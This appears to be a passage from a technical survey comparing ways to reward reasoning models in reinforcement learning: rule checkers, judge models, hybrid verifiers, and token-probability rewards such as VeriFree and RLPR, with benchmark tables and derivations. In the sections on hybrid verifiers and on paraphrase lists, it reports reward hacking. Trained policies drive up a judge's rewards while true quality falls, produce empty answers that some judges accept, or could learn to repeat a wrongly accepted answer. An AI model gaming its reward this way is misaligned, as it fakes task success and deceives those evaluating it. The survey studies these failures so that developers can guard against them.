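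The judge in *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reads the whole response, including the reasoning, and finds the final answer itself, without a separate extraction program. Its training examples came from 15 language models answering 17 existing test sets. GPT-4o labelled every example twice, and people checked the harder mathematics and the cases where the two labels differed. To teach the judge that wording can vary, the team generated three to five equivalent forms of each mathematical reference answer and rephrased the sentences in which models state their answers. This brought the training set to about 43,000 examples. The team trained judges with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, and all scored above 95% on the team's own tests. *CompassVerifier* (2025) introduced another family of judges, intended both for scoring tests and for supplying rewards during training.

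### What a judge recovers and what it admits

Ma and colleagues counted how many of 50,000 answers accepted by Gemini other checkers also accepted. Math-Verify accepted 22.2% and their own judge 78.7%. This comparison favours the judge, because it was trained on Gemini's verdicts. It also doesn't measure false positives, because Gemini had accepted every answer in the sample, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored 100%.

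A fair test of a checker also needs wrong answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong response, labelled by at least two people. The questions are divided equally among numeric answers, expressions, multiple choice and free text. A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which five strong judge models split three to two. The table gives the accuracy of several checkers.

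| Checker | VerifyBench | Free-text answers only | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0% | 51.6% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 61.0% | 57.6% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 81.1% | 79.6% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 92.0% | 87.6% | 72.4% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 95.9% | 91.4% | 87.9% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion | 82.5% | 87.2% | 78.1% |
| xVerify, 3 billion | 90.4% | 90.2% | 82.7% |
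| CompassVerifier, 3 billion | 90.0% | 88.6% | 84.6% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 92.6% | 89.4% | 87.9% |

Half of the responses in VerifyBench are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 50%. Math-Verify scored 51.6% on free text. If it accepted no wrong answers, it recognized about 3% of the correct ones. The specialized judges scored far higher, though both xVerify models in the table fell short of the 95% they had reached on their developers' tests.

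A checker that rejected every response would score 70.9% on VerifyBench-Hard, because 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong. This is why Math-Verify scores higher there than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The imbalance also shows that when strong judges disagree about a response, it is usually wrong, so some of them accept wrong answers too readily. According to Gupta and Joshi, *CompassVerifier* found the same thing.

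Judge models also reject some correct answers. They often mark as wrong a list that has the right values in a different order, or an unsimplified expression that equals the reference. GPT-4o correctly judged 94.8% of numerical answers in general, but only 87.1% of those with several values.

These scores depend a good deal on the reference answer. When Yan and colleagues left it out of the prompt, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and Qwen3-4B's from 92.0% to 74.4%. A judge given the reference only has to recognize an equivalent answer, which is much easier than working out the answer and which a small model can do well.

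Whether the exchange of false negatives for false positives is worthwhile depends on both rates. Suppose for the moment that a checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the content of a response. Correct responses then earn an average reward equal to the recall, and wrong ones earn an average equal to the false-positive rate, so that

average advantage of being correct = recall − false-positive rate

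Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of both error rates on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was 0.90. A judge model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.50. Replacing the rules with that judge would therefore have weakened the reward considerably. On free-text answers, even a mediocre judge does better than rules, which recognize almost no correct answers.

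### How accurate a judge must be

To test how a judge's accuracy affects training, Yan and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with rewards from different checkers, including four judge models. On three mathematics tests, the more accurate judges produced clear gains, while the weaker ones could leave the model worse than before. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with an accuracy of 81% or less on VerifyBench pushed the model below its starting point, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

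These numbers are a rough guide at best, because they come from only four judges and the boundary falls somewhere in the wide gap between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Checkers also can't all be ranked on a single scale by their accuracy on VerifyBench. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero successfully with rules, although a rule checker scores only 67% on the benchmark. It scores low because it rejects correct answers, many of them in formats that are rare in mathematics training.

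The weaker judges also did more harm than the formula above predicts. On a test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, recall minus the false-positive rate is twice the accuracy, minus one. For a judge with 81% accuracy this is 0.62, so correct responses should still have earned far more reward than wrong ones, and training should have been slower but still useful. The training questions may have been harder to judge than those in VerifyBench, which would explain part of the difference. The other likely reason is that the formula's assumption fails, because a judge makes its mistakes on particular kinds of answer and training can move the policy towards those kinds.

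### Calling the judge only after a rejection

Rule checkers almost never accept a wrong mathematical answer, so a developer can trust the answers they accept and send only the rejected ones to a judge model. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier. It saves computation and prevents a small judge from rejecting easy answers that the rules correctly accept.

They combined Math-Verify with several judges and measured precision and recall on DeepScaleR, one of the four mathematics sets. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on that set with each combination. The two middle columns below convert precision and recall into numbers of answers, for a sample containing 1,000 correct answers. The last column gives the average score on six mathematics tests at the best point of each training run.

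| Judge called after a rejection | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 935 | about 5 | 55.0% |
| General-purpose model, 1.5 billion parameters | 968 | about 14 | 57.3% |
| The same model, trained as a judge | 973 | about 17 | 55.6% |
| General-Reasoner's judge | 987 | about 6 | 57.0% |

The general-purpose model recovered 33 correct answers and accepted about 9 wrong ones, which raised the average score by 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%. On the hardest of the four sets, the same judge added 26 correct answers per 1,000 and, by the same calculation, about 33 wrong ones, so it would have been a poor choice there.

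Training that model as a judge improved both its precision and its recall on rejected answers, but the policy lost almost all of its gain. After about 450 steps, the judge's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same kind of answers fell steeply. Some judge models accept empty or contentless answers, and training can collapse when the policy starts producing them. The small number of wrong answers in the table did not predict this, because the table's answers came from a model that had never trained against the judge.

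The contrast was sharper on other data. When the policy was trained on the hardest mathematics set, General-Reasoner's judge raised the score from 58.7% to 60.6%, while the team's own trained judge lowered it to 55.5%. On general science, where Math-Verify had recognized only 47% of correct answers, General-Reasoner's judge raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 41.4% to 45.0%. The team's own judge lowered it to 35.9%, slightly below the untrained policy's 36.4%. The larger benefit on science is consistent with the rules' lower recall there, although each figure comes from a single run.

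In Huang and colleagues' tests, judges that wrote out reasoning before deciding were much easier to mislead than xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, so the form of the verdict seems to affect reliability. When they trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter xVerify as the second stage, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. They recommend using rules alone where the rules have high recall, and elsewhere a hybrid with a judge that answers directly.

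TinyV answers directly and runs only after Prime Verifier has rejected an answer. Xu and colleagues compared this setup with Prime Verifier alone on two 7-billion-parameter models. With TinyV, the average score on four mathematics tests rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for one model and from 57.2% to 60.0% for the other, while each training step took about 6% longer.

Much of that gain comes from one of the four tests, HardVerify-Math, for which the team selected questions whose answers cause false negatives. The first model's score rose by 10.0 points on this test and by an average of only 0.2 points on the other three. The second model's rose by 6.4 and 1.6 points, respectively. The training questions were also ones that Prime Verifier was known to misjudge, so the effect would probably be smaller with an ordinary training set. However, the team scored the other three tests with Prime Verifier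 itself, which could have hidden some improvement there.

Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is unreported. The higher test scores suggest that wrong acceptances did not outweigh the benefit of recovering correct answers in these runs, but they do not show how a stronger policy or a longer run would fare. TinyV was also trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong examples, whereas most of the answers that the rules reject from a weak policy are wrong. If only 100 of 1,000 rejected answers are correct, a judge that accepts 90% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones will accept 90 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so a third of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

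### Why a better classifier may add little

xVerify is far more accurate than Math-Verify at telling correct answers from wrong ones. As a reward, however, it improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points over Math-Verify, as Gupta and Joshi report. Ma and colleagues saw something similar. By Gemini's standard, their judge recognized more than three times as many correct answers as the rules did. After 120 training steps, the policy trained with it led by 2.0 points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and by 0.4 points on mathematics.

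One reason is that rule-based checkers often leave a judge little to correct. If a checker accepts 93% of correct answers, even a perfect judge can change the reward for only 7% of them. If those rejections are equally common for good and bad reasoning, correct responses still earn 0.93 on average and wrong ones almost nothing. The rewards therefore rank the reasoning correctly most of the time without a judge, as they did in the first section when wording shares were equal.

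The policy also adapts to its checker. Gupta and Joshi mention that policies learned to put their answers in the box that Math-Verify looks for. This prevents many of the rejections of correct answers that lower a rule checker's score in classification tests. Those tests miss the improvement because they use a fixed collection of answers from many models in many formats. Early in training, the checker still rejects correct answers from a policy that hasn't learned the format, but afterwards it can be nearly as useful as a judge.

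This adaptation has limits. A policy can easily learn to put its answers in a box, which works for every question, but it is much less likely to guess that the reference for one particular question is "Any odd number of participants". In Xu and colleagues' experiments, where ordinary language was the main cause of the errors, false negatives remained common throughout training. Judges should therefore help most on questions with free-text answers, and the larger gain on general science is consistent with this. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the run with rules stopped improving on MMLU-Pro after about 60 steps, while the run with the judge was still improving at 120, so a short experiment may understate the judge's benefit.

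Even a judge model that works well makes training more demanding. Zhou and colleagues object that the developer needs a strong judge to begin with, has to guard against the policy exploiting it, and must keep a second model in memory throughout training. Their own reward is based on the likelihood of the reference answer and needs no judge, but it again depends on how the reference is worded.

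## May 2025: rewarding the probability of the reference, and adding equivalent answers

VeriFree, a judge-free method from Zhou and colleagues, rewards a reasoning trace with the probability of the reference answer given the question and the trace, π(y*|x,z). It also uses this probability to set how strongly the policy learns to write the reference answer itself.

### From exact match to a probability

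For each question, the policy generates eight responses. A program cuts each response where the reasoning ends, inserts the reference and runs the policy once over the combined text to get the probability of every token in the reference. This adds little computation because the policy doesn't generate anything new.

The prompt asks for the answer between two tags, and the software that splits text into tokens may merge the last character of the opening tag with whatever follows it. Swapping in the reference answer can then change the tokens just before it, which leaves a sequence the policy didn't write. Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the response one character before the end of the opening tag. Training became unstable when they cut at the end of the tag instead.

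The reward follows from exact match. Suppose only the string y* counts as correct. After a trace z, the policy might write any answer y, so the expected reward is a sum over all possible answers:

Σ π(y|x,z) × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] = π(y*|x,z)

Every term except the one for y* is zero, so the sum reduces to the probability of the reference. Averaging over the traces the policy might write gives the quantity that training should increase. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, is the average over traces of

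π(y*|x,z) × [∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(y*|x,z)]

The part with ∇log π(z|x) makes the trace more probable, and the part with ∇log π(y*|x,z) makes the reference more probable after that trace. Zhou and colleagues replace the weight on the trace with its group-relative advantage over the other seven traces, and leave the weight on the answer unchanged. This replacement reduces the noise in the update without changing its average. Without the replacement, the final accuracy of their smallest model was more than 3% lower.

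VeriFree is also less noisy than exact match. After trace A in the first section's example, the policy writes "No" with probability 0.09. Exact match then gives a reward of 1 about once in eleven attempts and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.09 every time. To prove the general result, Zhou and colleagues split the variance of the exact-match update into a part due to the choice of trace and a part due to the answer drawn after it. VeriFree removes the second part, which can't be negative, so its total variance can't be higher.

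VeriFree weights the reference answer by its probability after the reasoning trace, whereas two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, always give it a weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues describe a trace that ends in "a total of 7 apples" when the reference is 6. A fixed weight would train the policy to write 6 after reasoning that led to 7, but VeriFree gives the reference almost no weight here because 6 is improbable after that trace. When Zhou and colleagues trained a policy with JEPO on their general question set, its reasoning shrank until it wrote almost nothing but answers.

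But VeriFree's weight is also small when the reasoning is right and the wording differs from the reference. After trace A, the policy learns to write "No" with a weight of only 0.09, so it learns the reference wording most slowly when it is least likely to use it.

### The step that fails with several wordings

The derivation fails at the step that reduces the sum to a single term. If any answer with the same meaning as y* earns a reward of 1, the sum has a term for every member of the equivalence class C, and the expected reward is P(C|x,z). VeriFree keeps only the term for y*. Zhou and colleagues give 8/5 and 1.6 as an example of equivalent answers. If a policy writes "1.6" with probability 0.6 and "8/5" with probability 0.3, a perfect checker gives an average reward of 0.9, while VeriFree gives 0.3 if the reference is "8/5".

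The variance result still holds, but only in comparison with exact match. When wording shares differ between traces, VeriFree measures the wrong quantity, though with less noise. Gupta and Joshi describe this as a trade-off in which VeriFree avoids the false positives of judge models but takes on the false negatives of exact match.

A checker that accepts equivalent answers reinforces whichever correct wording the policy wrote, so this policy would mostly keep writing "1.6". VeriFree always reinforces the reference wording, "8/5", which may over time raise the share of correct answers written that way.

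### Results against a judge

Zhou and colleagues built their training set from the questions Ma and colleagues had collected for General-Reasoner. They kept those with reference answers of fewer than seven tokens and had a 72-billion-parameter model filter out poor items, which left about 61,000. They then trained three Qwen3 models with VeriFree and, for comparison, with General-Reasoner's judge. The table gives accuracy on two multiple-choice tests.

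| Test and model size | Before training | Judge | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 1.7 billion | 17.7% | 36.4% | 30.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 4 billion | 24.7% | 44.4% | 42.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8 billion | 38.9% | 43.9% | 44.4% |

VeriFree roughly matches the judge on MMLU-Pro, leading by 1.3 points with the largest model. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so random variation in which questions were chosen moves each score by only about 0.4 points, and the lead is probably real for these two trained models. A second training run might still have reversed it. GPQA-Diamond is much smaller, and VeriFree's score there with the largest model ranged from 43.9% to 48.5% under different sampling settings. On that test, only the judge's 6-point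 lead with the smallest model stands out.

The comparison also tests the effect of wording less well than it seems to. The judge accepts equivalent answers, but its reward included General-Reasoner's deduction for differences in length, so both rewards pushed the policy towards answers that resembled the reference.

VeriFree reached a given accuracy in fewer steps than the judge-based method, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this to VeriFree's lower noise. They argue that the two methods optimize the same expected reward, but that is true only if each question has one correct string and the judge's deductions are ignored. The lower noise may well explain the faster learning, though the experiment doesn't separate its effect from those of the other differences between the rewards.

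They also found that the average probability of the reference rose along with MMLU-Pro accuracy while the 8-billion-parameter model trained, with a correlation of 0.82. They take this as evidence that the probability measures reasoning ability. But almost any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and this correlation compares stages of training, not traces for the same question. The probability also rose more than accuracy did, from roughly 0.15 to 0.40, while accuracy went from about 60% to 67%. The two figures come from different questions, so they can't be compared exactly, but a good part of the increase in probability may have come from the model learning how the references are worded.

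### What short answers and multiple choice hide

The length filter removed most of the questions on which wording could seriously distort the reward. A six-token reference answer has few places where its wording can differ from the policy's, and a policy can soon learn to give short answers. Still, one of the training examples that Zhou and colleagues print shows a mismatch. The question asks what type of object astronomers use with the period-luminosity relation to determine distances. The trained model reasons correctly and answers "Cepheid variables", but the reference is "cepheid variable stars". Exact match would give this answer zero. VeriFree's reward depends on the probability the policy gives to a lower-case "cepheid" followed by a singular "variable", neither of which has anything to do with astronomy.

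They also tried the General-Reasoner data without the length filter. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 63.2% on MMLU-Pro (63.5% with the filter), 34.5% on SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions in many fields (35.1% with the filter), and 45.5% on GPQA-Diamond (42.4% with the filter). Longer references therefore did no obvious harm, but the policy may not have learned much from them. If every token of a reference has a probability of 0.9, six tokens together have a probability of 0.53, but a hundred have 0.00003. The reward for a hundred-token reference is then close to zero after every trace, so the policy gets almost no update from that question. The short answers in the same dataset may have been enough to produce these scores.

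Kwiatkowski and colleagues removed this support by training only on long answers, including mathematical proofs. Training with VeriFree's reward then made no progress, because the probabilities of the reference answers were close to zero.

The final answer on the multiple-choice tests is a single letter, so a policy loses nothing at test time by wording its conclusions differently from a reference. These tests are useful for measuring whether training improved the reasoning, but they can't show whether the policy gives better answers in its own words. The options also help the model. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) rewrote four benchmarks as open questions and found that the multiple-choice versions had inflated scores by up to 20 percentage points. Inflation that large could hide a difference between two training methods, although it affects both.

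Zhou and colleagues did use open questions for mathematics, with Math-Verify as the checker, and the results were uneven. The 8-billion-parameter VeriFree model scored 50.2% on OlympiadBench, against 41.8% for the judge-trained model. On Minerva Math it scored 30.5%, below both the judge-trained model (39.0%) and the untrained model (38.2%). The Minerva scores were closer when averaged over four attempts per question, at 34.7% against 36.5%.

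Zhou and colleagues defend using a single reference by comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning, where a model learns from examples in one fixed style yet still learns to follow instructions in general. They argue that a pretrained model already has a broad grasp of what counts as correct. Their defense is plausible as long as good reasoning raises the probability of the reference by more than differences in style lower it. The reference "cepheid variable stars" is probably still more likely after a trace about Cepheids than after one about supernovae. But the reward may depend mostly on phrasing when two traces both reach Cepheids.

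### Sum, average or maximum

The direct remedy is to put the missing terms back. Given a set S of accepted wordings, the reward becomes

R(z) = Σ π(y|x,z), summed over every y in S

This is the expected reward under a checker that accepts exactly the wordings in S. Each sample contains only one complete answer, so the probabilities can be added without double counting, provided each wording appears once in S and includes its end marker. If S contained the whole equivalence class, the reward would be P(C|x,z).

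The next table extends the quantum physics example. As before, trace A leads to a correct answer with probability 0.9 and trace B with probability 0.3. The list has three wordings. The probabilities are hypothetical.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (the reference) | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| "Quantum physics is not deterministic." | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| "No, it is not." | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Correct wordings not on the list | 0.15 | 0.03 |
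| Sum over the list | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Average over the list | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Maximum over the list | 0.60 | 0.15 |

With the reference alone, B ranks higher than A. Taking the sum, average or maximum over the list ranks A higher, but the three methods behave differently as the list grows.

The average is the sum divided by the number of wordings. That number is the same for every trace of a question, so the average ranks a question's traces in the same order as the sum. But it shrinks the rewards for questions with long lists. VeriFree doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so a question with ten listed wordings would have a tenth of the influence it has under the sum. Adding a wording that the policy never uses would lower the average but not change the sum.

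The maximum can get the ranking wrong. If a trace spread its 0.9 probability evenly over nine listed wordings, its maximum would be 0.10, ranking it below trace B at 0.15. The maximum also rewards the policy for concentrating probability on one wording, which doesn't make its answers more correct. Of the three, only the sum estimates the probability of a correct answer. It also lets the policy keep its own phrasing, because moving probability between listed wordings doesn't change the reward.

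### Zhou and colleagues' experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested whether adding equivalent answers helps on MATH-12k, a set of 12,000 competition problems. To collect equivalent answers for each problem, they sampled answers from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained on these problems with a rule checker, and kept those that Math-Verify accepted. They then trained two versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 with VeriFree, one on the original data and one on the extended data, and tested both on four sets of mathematics problems. The equivalent answers improved results only slightly, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that relying on one reference is a minor limitation.

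Neither the first version of their paper (May 2025) nor the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 gives a formula or states whether the equivalent answers were summed in one reward or used as separate training items. The phrase "extended dataset" suggests separate items, but a set of answers for each question would also be consistent with summing them.

For VeriFree itself, making each wording a separate item pushes the policy in the same average direction as summing the rewards, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Suppose the three wordings in the table become three items and the group consists of traces A and B. Measured against the group average, trace A has an advantage of −0.03 on the item with "No", +0.285 on the item with the full sentence and −0.015 on the item with "No, it is not." These add up to +0.24, A's advantage under the summed reward. Separate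 items are noisier and take more compute, since each needs its own set of traces.

The choice matters much more for algorithms that divide by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek-AI's does. Each item's advantages then become +1 and −1, however small the difference between the rewards. Trace A gets −1 on two items and +1 on one, for a total of −1, so the update favours the worse trace. Summing before dividing gives A an advantage of +1. Anyone repeating the experiment with such an algorithm would have to sum the wordings within each reward.

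Either way, several features of the experiment made a large gain unlikely. Mathematical answers vary mostly in notation. The extended data included only equivalents that Math-Verify accepted, so it left out those that rules fail to recognize, including the ordinary-language answers that Xu and colleagues found to be the most common cause of false negatives. The model that supplied the answers had been trained on the same problems with a rule checker, and its answers probably already followed a standard style.

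Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments suggests that VeriFree lost little on these problems by crediting only one notation. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on MATH-12k with VeriFree and with a rule checker that accepts many notational variants. VeriFree scored 84.6% on MATH-500 and 50.2% on OlympiadBench, while the rule checker scored 83.8% and 50.1%. If crediting only one notation had hurt training much, the rule checker should have scored higher. The slight gain from adding equivalent answers is therefore good evidence of how much they help in mathematics, but weak evidence of how much they help on questions with answers in words.

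### Sampling from the list or from the policy

Four months after VeriFree, several of the same researchers replaced the single reference with a set of correct answers. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability of success after a trace as the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings in that set. It compares two ways to estimate this sum. One draws a wording at random from the set and multiplies its probability by the number of wordings. The other has the policy write an answer and checks whether it belongs to the set.

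Both estimates are right on average, but they can differ greatly in noise. For trace A and the list of three, drawing a wording at random gives 0.27, 1.80 or 0.18, with an average of 0.75 and a variance of 0.55. Letting the policy write an answer gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, for a variance of 0.19. In the worst case, where all the probability P falls on one of n wordings, the variances are

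- (n − 1) × P² for a wording drawn from the list
- P × (1 − P) for an answer written by the policy

Sampling from the policy therefore has the lower worst-case variance whenever P is at least 1/n. Many questions have a large number of correct wordings, so Zhou and colleagues sampled several answers after each trace in their experiments. Checking those answers required the checker that VeriFree was meant to remove.

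Their result isn't evidence against summing over a short list, because the noise comes from drawing one wording at random. Computing the probabilities of all three wordings gives exactly 0.75 every time. Their training procedure allows for a set built by rephrasing the reference, but the experiments don't use one as a reward. As of December 2026, no published study appears to train a reasoning model on a sum over paraphrases of the reference. Later likelihood rewards, such as the one in *GeneralThinker*, still score a single answer.

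### What a list of paraphrases would need

An incomplete list can still be useful. With a list, the reward is P(C|x,z) multiplied by the fraction of C's probability that the list covers, so coverage replaces the wording share. In the table, the list covers 83% of the correct probability after trace A and 90% after trace B, compared with wording shares of 10% and 50% for the reference alone. If a list covers at least half of the correct probability after every trace, coverage differs between traces by at most a factor of two, so a trace that is more than twice as likely as another to lead to a correct answer always ranks higher.

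Reaching half is probably easy for names and short phrases but hard for sentences. A sentence whose wording can vary in three places, with four choices at each, has 64 forms. A paraphrasing model may also produce sentences that the policy would never write, which add almost nothing to the sum. Sampling answers from the policy before training and keeping the correct ones would be more efficient, and is similar to what Zhou and colleagues did with their larger model. But the policy's style changes during training, so the list might need updating.

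Scoring each added wording takes little compute. If the program stores its intermediate results for the trace, it has to process only the tokens of the new wording. On MMLU-Pro, responses from the 8-billion-parameter VeriFree model averaged 776 tokens, so ten more answers of six tokens each would add about 8% to the text to process. Using the ten wordings as separate items would require ten more groups of traces.

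Finding truly equivalent wordings is harder. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026) point out in *AutoVerifier* that whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π can depend on the question and on how strictly the grader scores. Adding 1 + 3.14 to the list rewards traces that round too early if the question asks for an exact value, but leaving it out penalizes good traces if the question asks for two decimal places. A program that paraphrases the reference without seeing the question can't tell these cases apart. The alias "Everton F. C." in Si and colleagues' training data was a mistake of this kind.

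Longer lists also tend to contain more mistakes. If 5% of generated paraphrases are wrong and the errors are independent, a list of ten has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. The policy can then get the full reward by writing that wrong answer every time, and training will push it to do so if its reasoning traces already lead to that answer.

A list is still easier to protect from exploitation than a judge model. It is fixed before training, so a developer can have a strong model or a person check each entry once, and an empty or meaningless answer earns nothing unless someone has listed it. A judge must score whatever the policy writes, including answers unlike any it was trained on. However, a list gives no credit for a correct wording that nobody anticipated. Xiao and colleagues later tried to fix this by crediting the policy's own answers.

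## June 2025 to 2026: combining token probabilities across the answer and across steps

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, so one unexpected word can reduce the reward to almost nothing, even when the policy predicts the rest of the answer well. In June 2025, Yu and colleagues proposed RLPR, which averages the token probabilities instead. RLPR still scores a single fixed wording, but one unexpected word lowers the reward less.

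### The price of one unexpected word

Yu and colleagues give the example of a three-token reference whose first token is improbable, as it would be if the policy gave a synonym a higher probability. The token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another.

| Formula | First token at 0.01 | First token at 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 5.0 |
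| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.54 | 0.55 | 1.02 |

When the reward is the product of the token probabilities, a fivefold difference in one token's probability changes the reward fivefold. The arithmetic mean hardly changes, because one token in an answer of n tokens can shift it by at most 1/n.

That limit protects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, but it also applies to the token that carries the answer. In the first section's example, the reference was "Quantum physics is not deterministic". The sound trace made "Quantum" improbable, and the unsound trace made "not" improbable. The next table shows scores for both traces and for a version of the sound trace that makes "Quantum" a hundred times less likely.

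| Formula | Sound, "Quantum" at 0.10 | Sound, "Quantum" at 0.001 | Unsound, "not" at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.075 | 0.00075 | 0.067 |
| Geometric mean | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.766 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Logarithm of the product | −2.6 | −7.2 | −2.7 |

When "Quantum" has a probability of 0.001, the product scores the unsound trace about 90 times higher than the sound one. The arithmetic mean gives them equal scores, which is a clear improvement but still a poor reward for telling right reasoning from wrong. The mean roughly measures the fraction of the reference's tokens to which the policy assigns high probability, so a sound trace that makes two words unlikely can score below an unsound trace that makes only the decisive word unlikely. If the reference is a single token, such as "No", all the averages equal the product.

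### RLPR against human labels

Yu and colleagues tested how well the average separates correct responses from wrong ones. They collected eight responses to each question from General-Reasoner's training set and from DeepScaleR, and people marked every response as correct or wrong. They kept 50 questions from each set that had both correct and wrong responses. They then measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a random correct response gets a higher reward than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

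On the general questions, a rule checker scored 0.61 and General-Reasoner's judge scored 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put RLPR at about 0.90, which fits Yu and colleagues' statement that it beat the judge by at least 20%. Mathematics left little room for improvement because the rule checker already scored 0.95. The judge scored 0.92 there, and RLPR scored at least 2% more than the judge. RLPR beat the judge in both fields even when its probabilities came from a model with only half a billion parameters.

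For a checker that only accepts or rejects, ROC-AUC is tied to the error rates discussed earlier:

ROC-AUC = ½ + ½ × (recall − false-positive rate)

A score of 0.61 therefore means a difference of 0.22. If the rules accepted no wrong answers, they recognized about 22% of the correct ones, which is the rate Ma and colleagues found for Math-Verify on similar questions. So RLPR's lead over the rules probably comes mostly from correct answers that the rules rejected.

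This is the most direct evidence so far that differences in wording share do not usually put responses in the wrong order, because the test compares responses to the same question, as training does. Still, a score of 0.90 means that one pair in ten is in the wrong order, and the test does not distinguish pairs reversed by wording from pairs reversed for other reasons. Gupta and Joshi conclude that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit.

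### Results after training

Yu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on about 77,000 non-mathematical questions from General-Reasoner's collection, without VeriFree's limit on the length of the reference answer. Two of the benchmarks, Minerva and TheoremQA, which asks for applications of theorems, have open answers. The team graded these with language models, so a correct answer worded differently from the reference could count.

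| Training reward | MMLU-Pro | TheoremQA | Minerva | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.3% | 41.4% | 37.6% | 40.9% |
| Rule checker | 55.1% | 52.2% | 54.9% | 52.6% |
| General-Reasoner's judge | 55.4% | 52.1% | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| VeriFree | 53.8% | 47.6% | 49.0% | 49.4% |
| RLPR | 56.0% | 55.4% | 56.5% | 53.6% |

RLPR beat the rules by only one point on average, although its ROC-AUC was far higher. Judge models show the same pattern. RLPR's lead was 3.8 points for a Llama model and 0.7 for a small Gemma model.

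When Yu and colleagues replaced the average token probability with the likelihood of the whole answer, scores fell to 33.5% on TheoremQA and 34.2% on Minerva, below the untrained model. They write the likelihood with an nth root in one place, but their discussion of this experiment fits only the plain product. Sensitivity to synonyms alone can hardly explain a fall of 22 points. VeriFree also uses the product and did much better, but its references were shorter than seven tokens. Most of the fall therefore probably came from long references, whose probability is close to zero after any reasoning trace.

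In *P2S* (AAAI 2026), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several rewards and had three language models judge whether its answers were equivalent to the references. On DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, RLPR averaged 67.6%, General-Reasoner's method 66.5% and VeriFree 63.3%. On medical exam questions, all three were within two points of the untrained model's 21.8%. The DROP result favours RLPR over VeriFree's product of token probabilities on answers in words, but the paper describes RLPR's reward as a sum of log-probabilities, so it is unclear whether the experiment averaged the token probabilities.

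The medical results also depended heavily on the grader. General-Reasoner's judge accepted 27.5% of the answers from the policy trained with that judge's rewards, while Claude accepted 19.2% and GPT-4o 17.2%.

### Subtracting the probability without reasoning

Some references are easy to guess, so a high probability does not always mean the reasoning was good. RLPR therefore computes a baseline b, the average token probability of the reference when the policy answers without reasoning. It subtracts b from the reward r of each trace and sets negative results to zero.

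As noted earlier, subtracting a fixed baseline cannot reorder the traces. Without that last step, it would not even change their advantages:

(rᵢ − b) − average of (rⱼ − b) = rᵢ − average of rⱼ

The standard deviation does not change either. Correcting for wording would require dividing each trace's reward by that trace's own wording share, and a number computed before any trace exists cannot account for that share.

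Setting negative results to zero can turn a ranking of two traces into a tie but never reverse it, because as r rises, the clipped reward either rises or stays at zero. In the running example with the reference "No", the better trace A has a reward of 0.09 and the worse trace B has 0.15, so clipping cannot rank A above B.

| Baseline | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
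| 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy had a 0.4 probability of being right when answering immediately, and half of that was on the bare word "No", the baseline would be 0.20. Trace A raises the probability of a correct answer to 0.9 but gets no reward, because it also makes the policy more likely to answer in full sentences.

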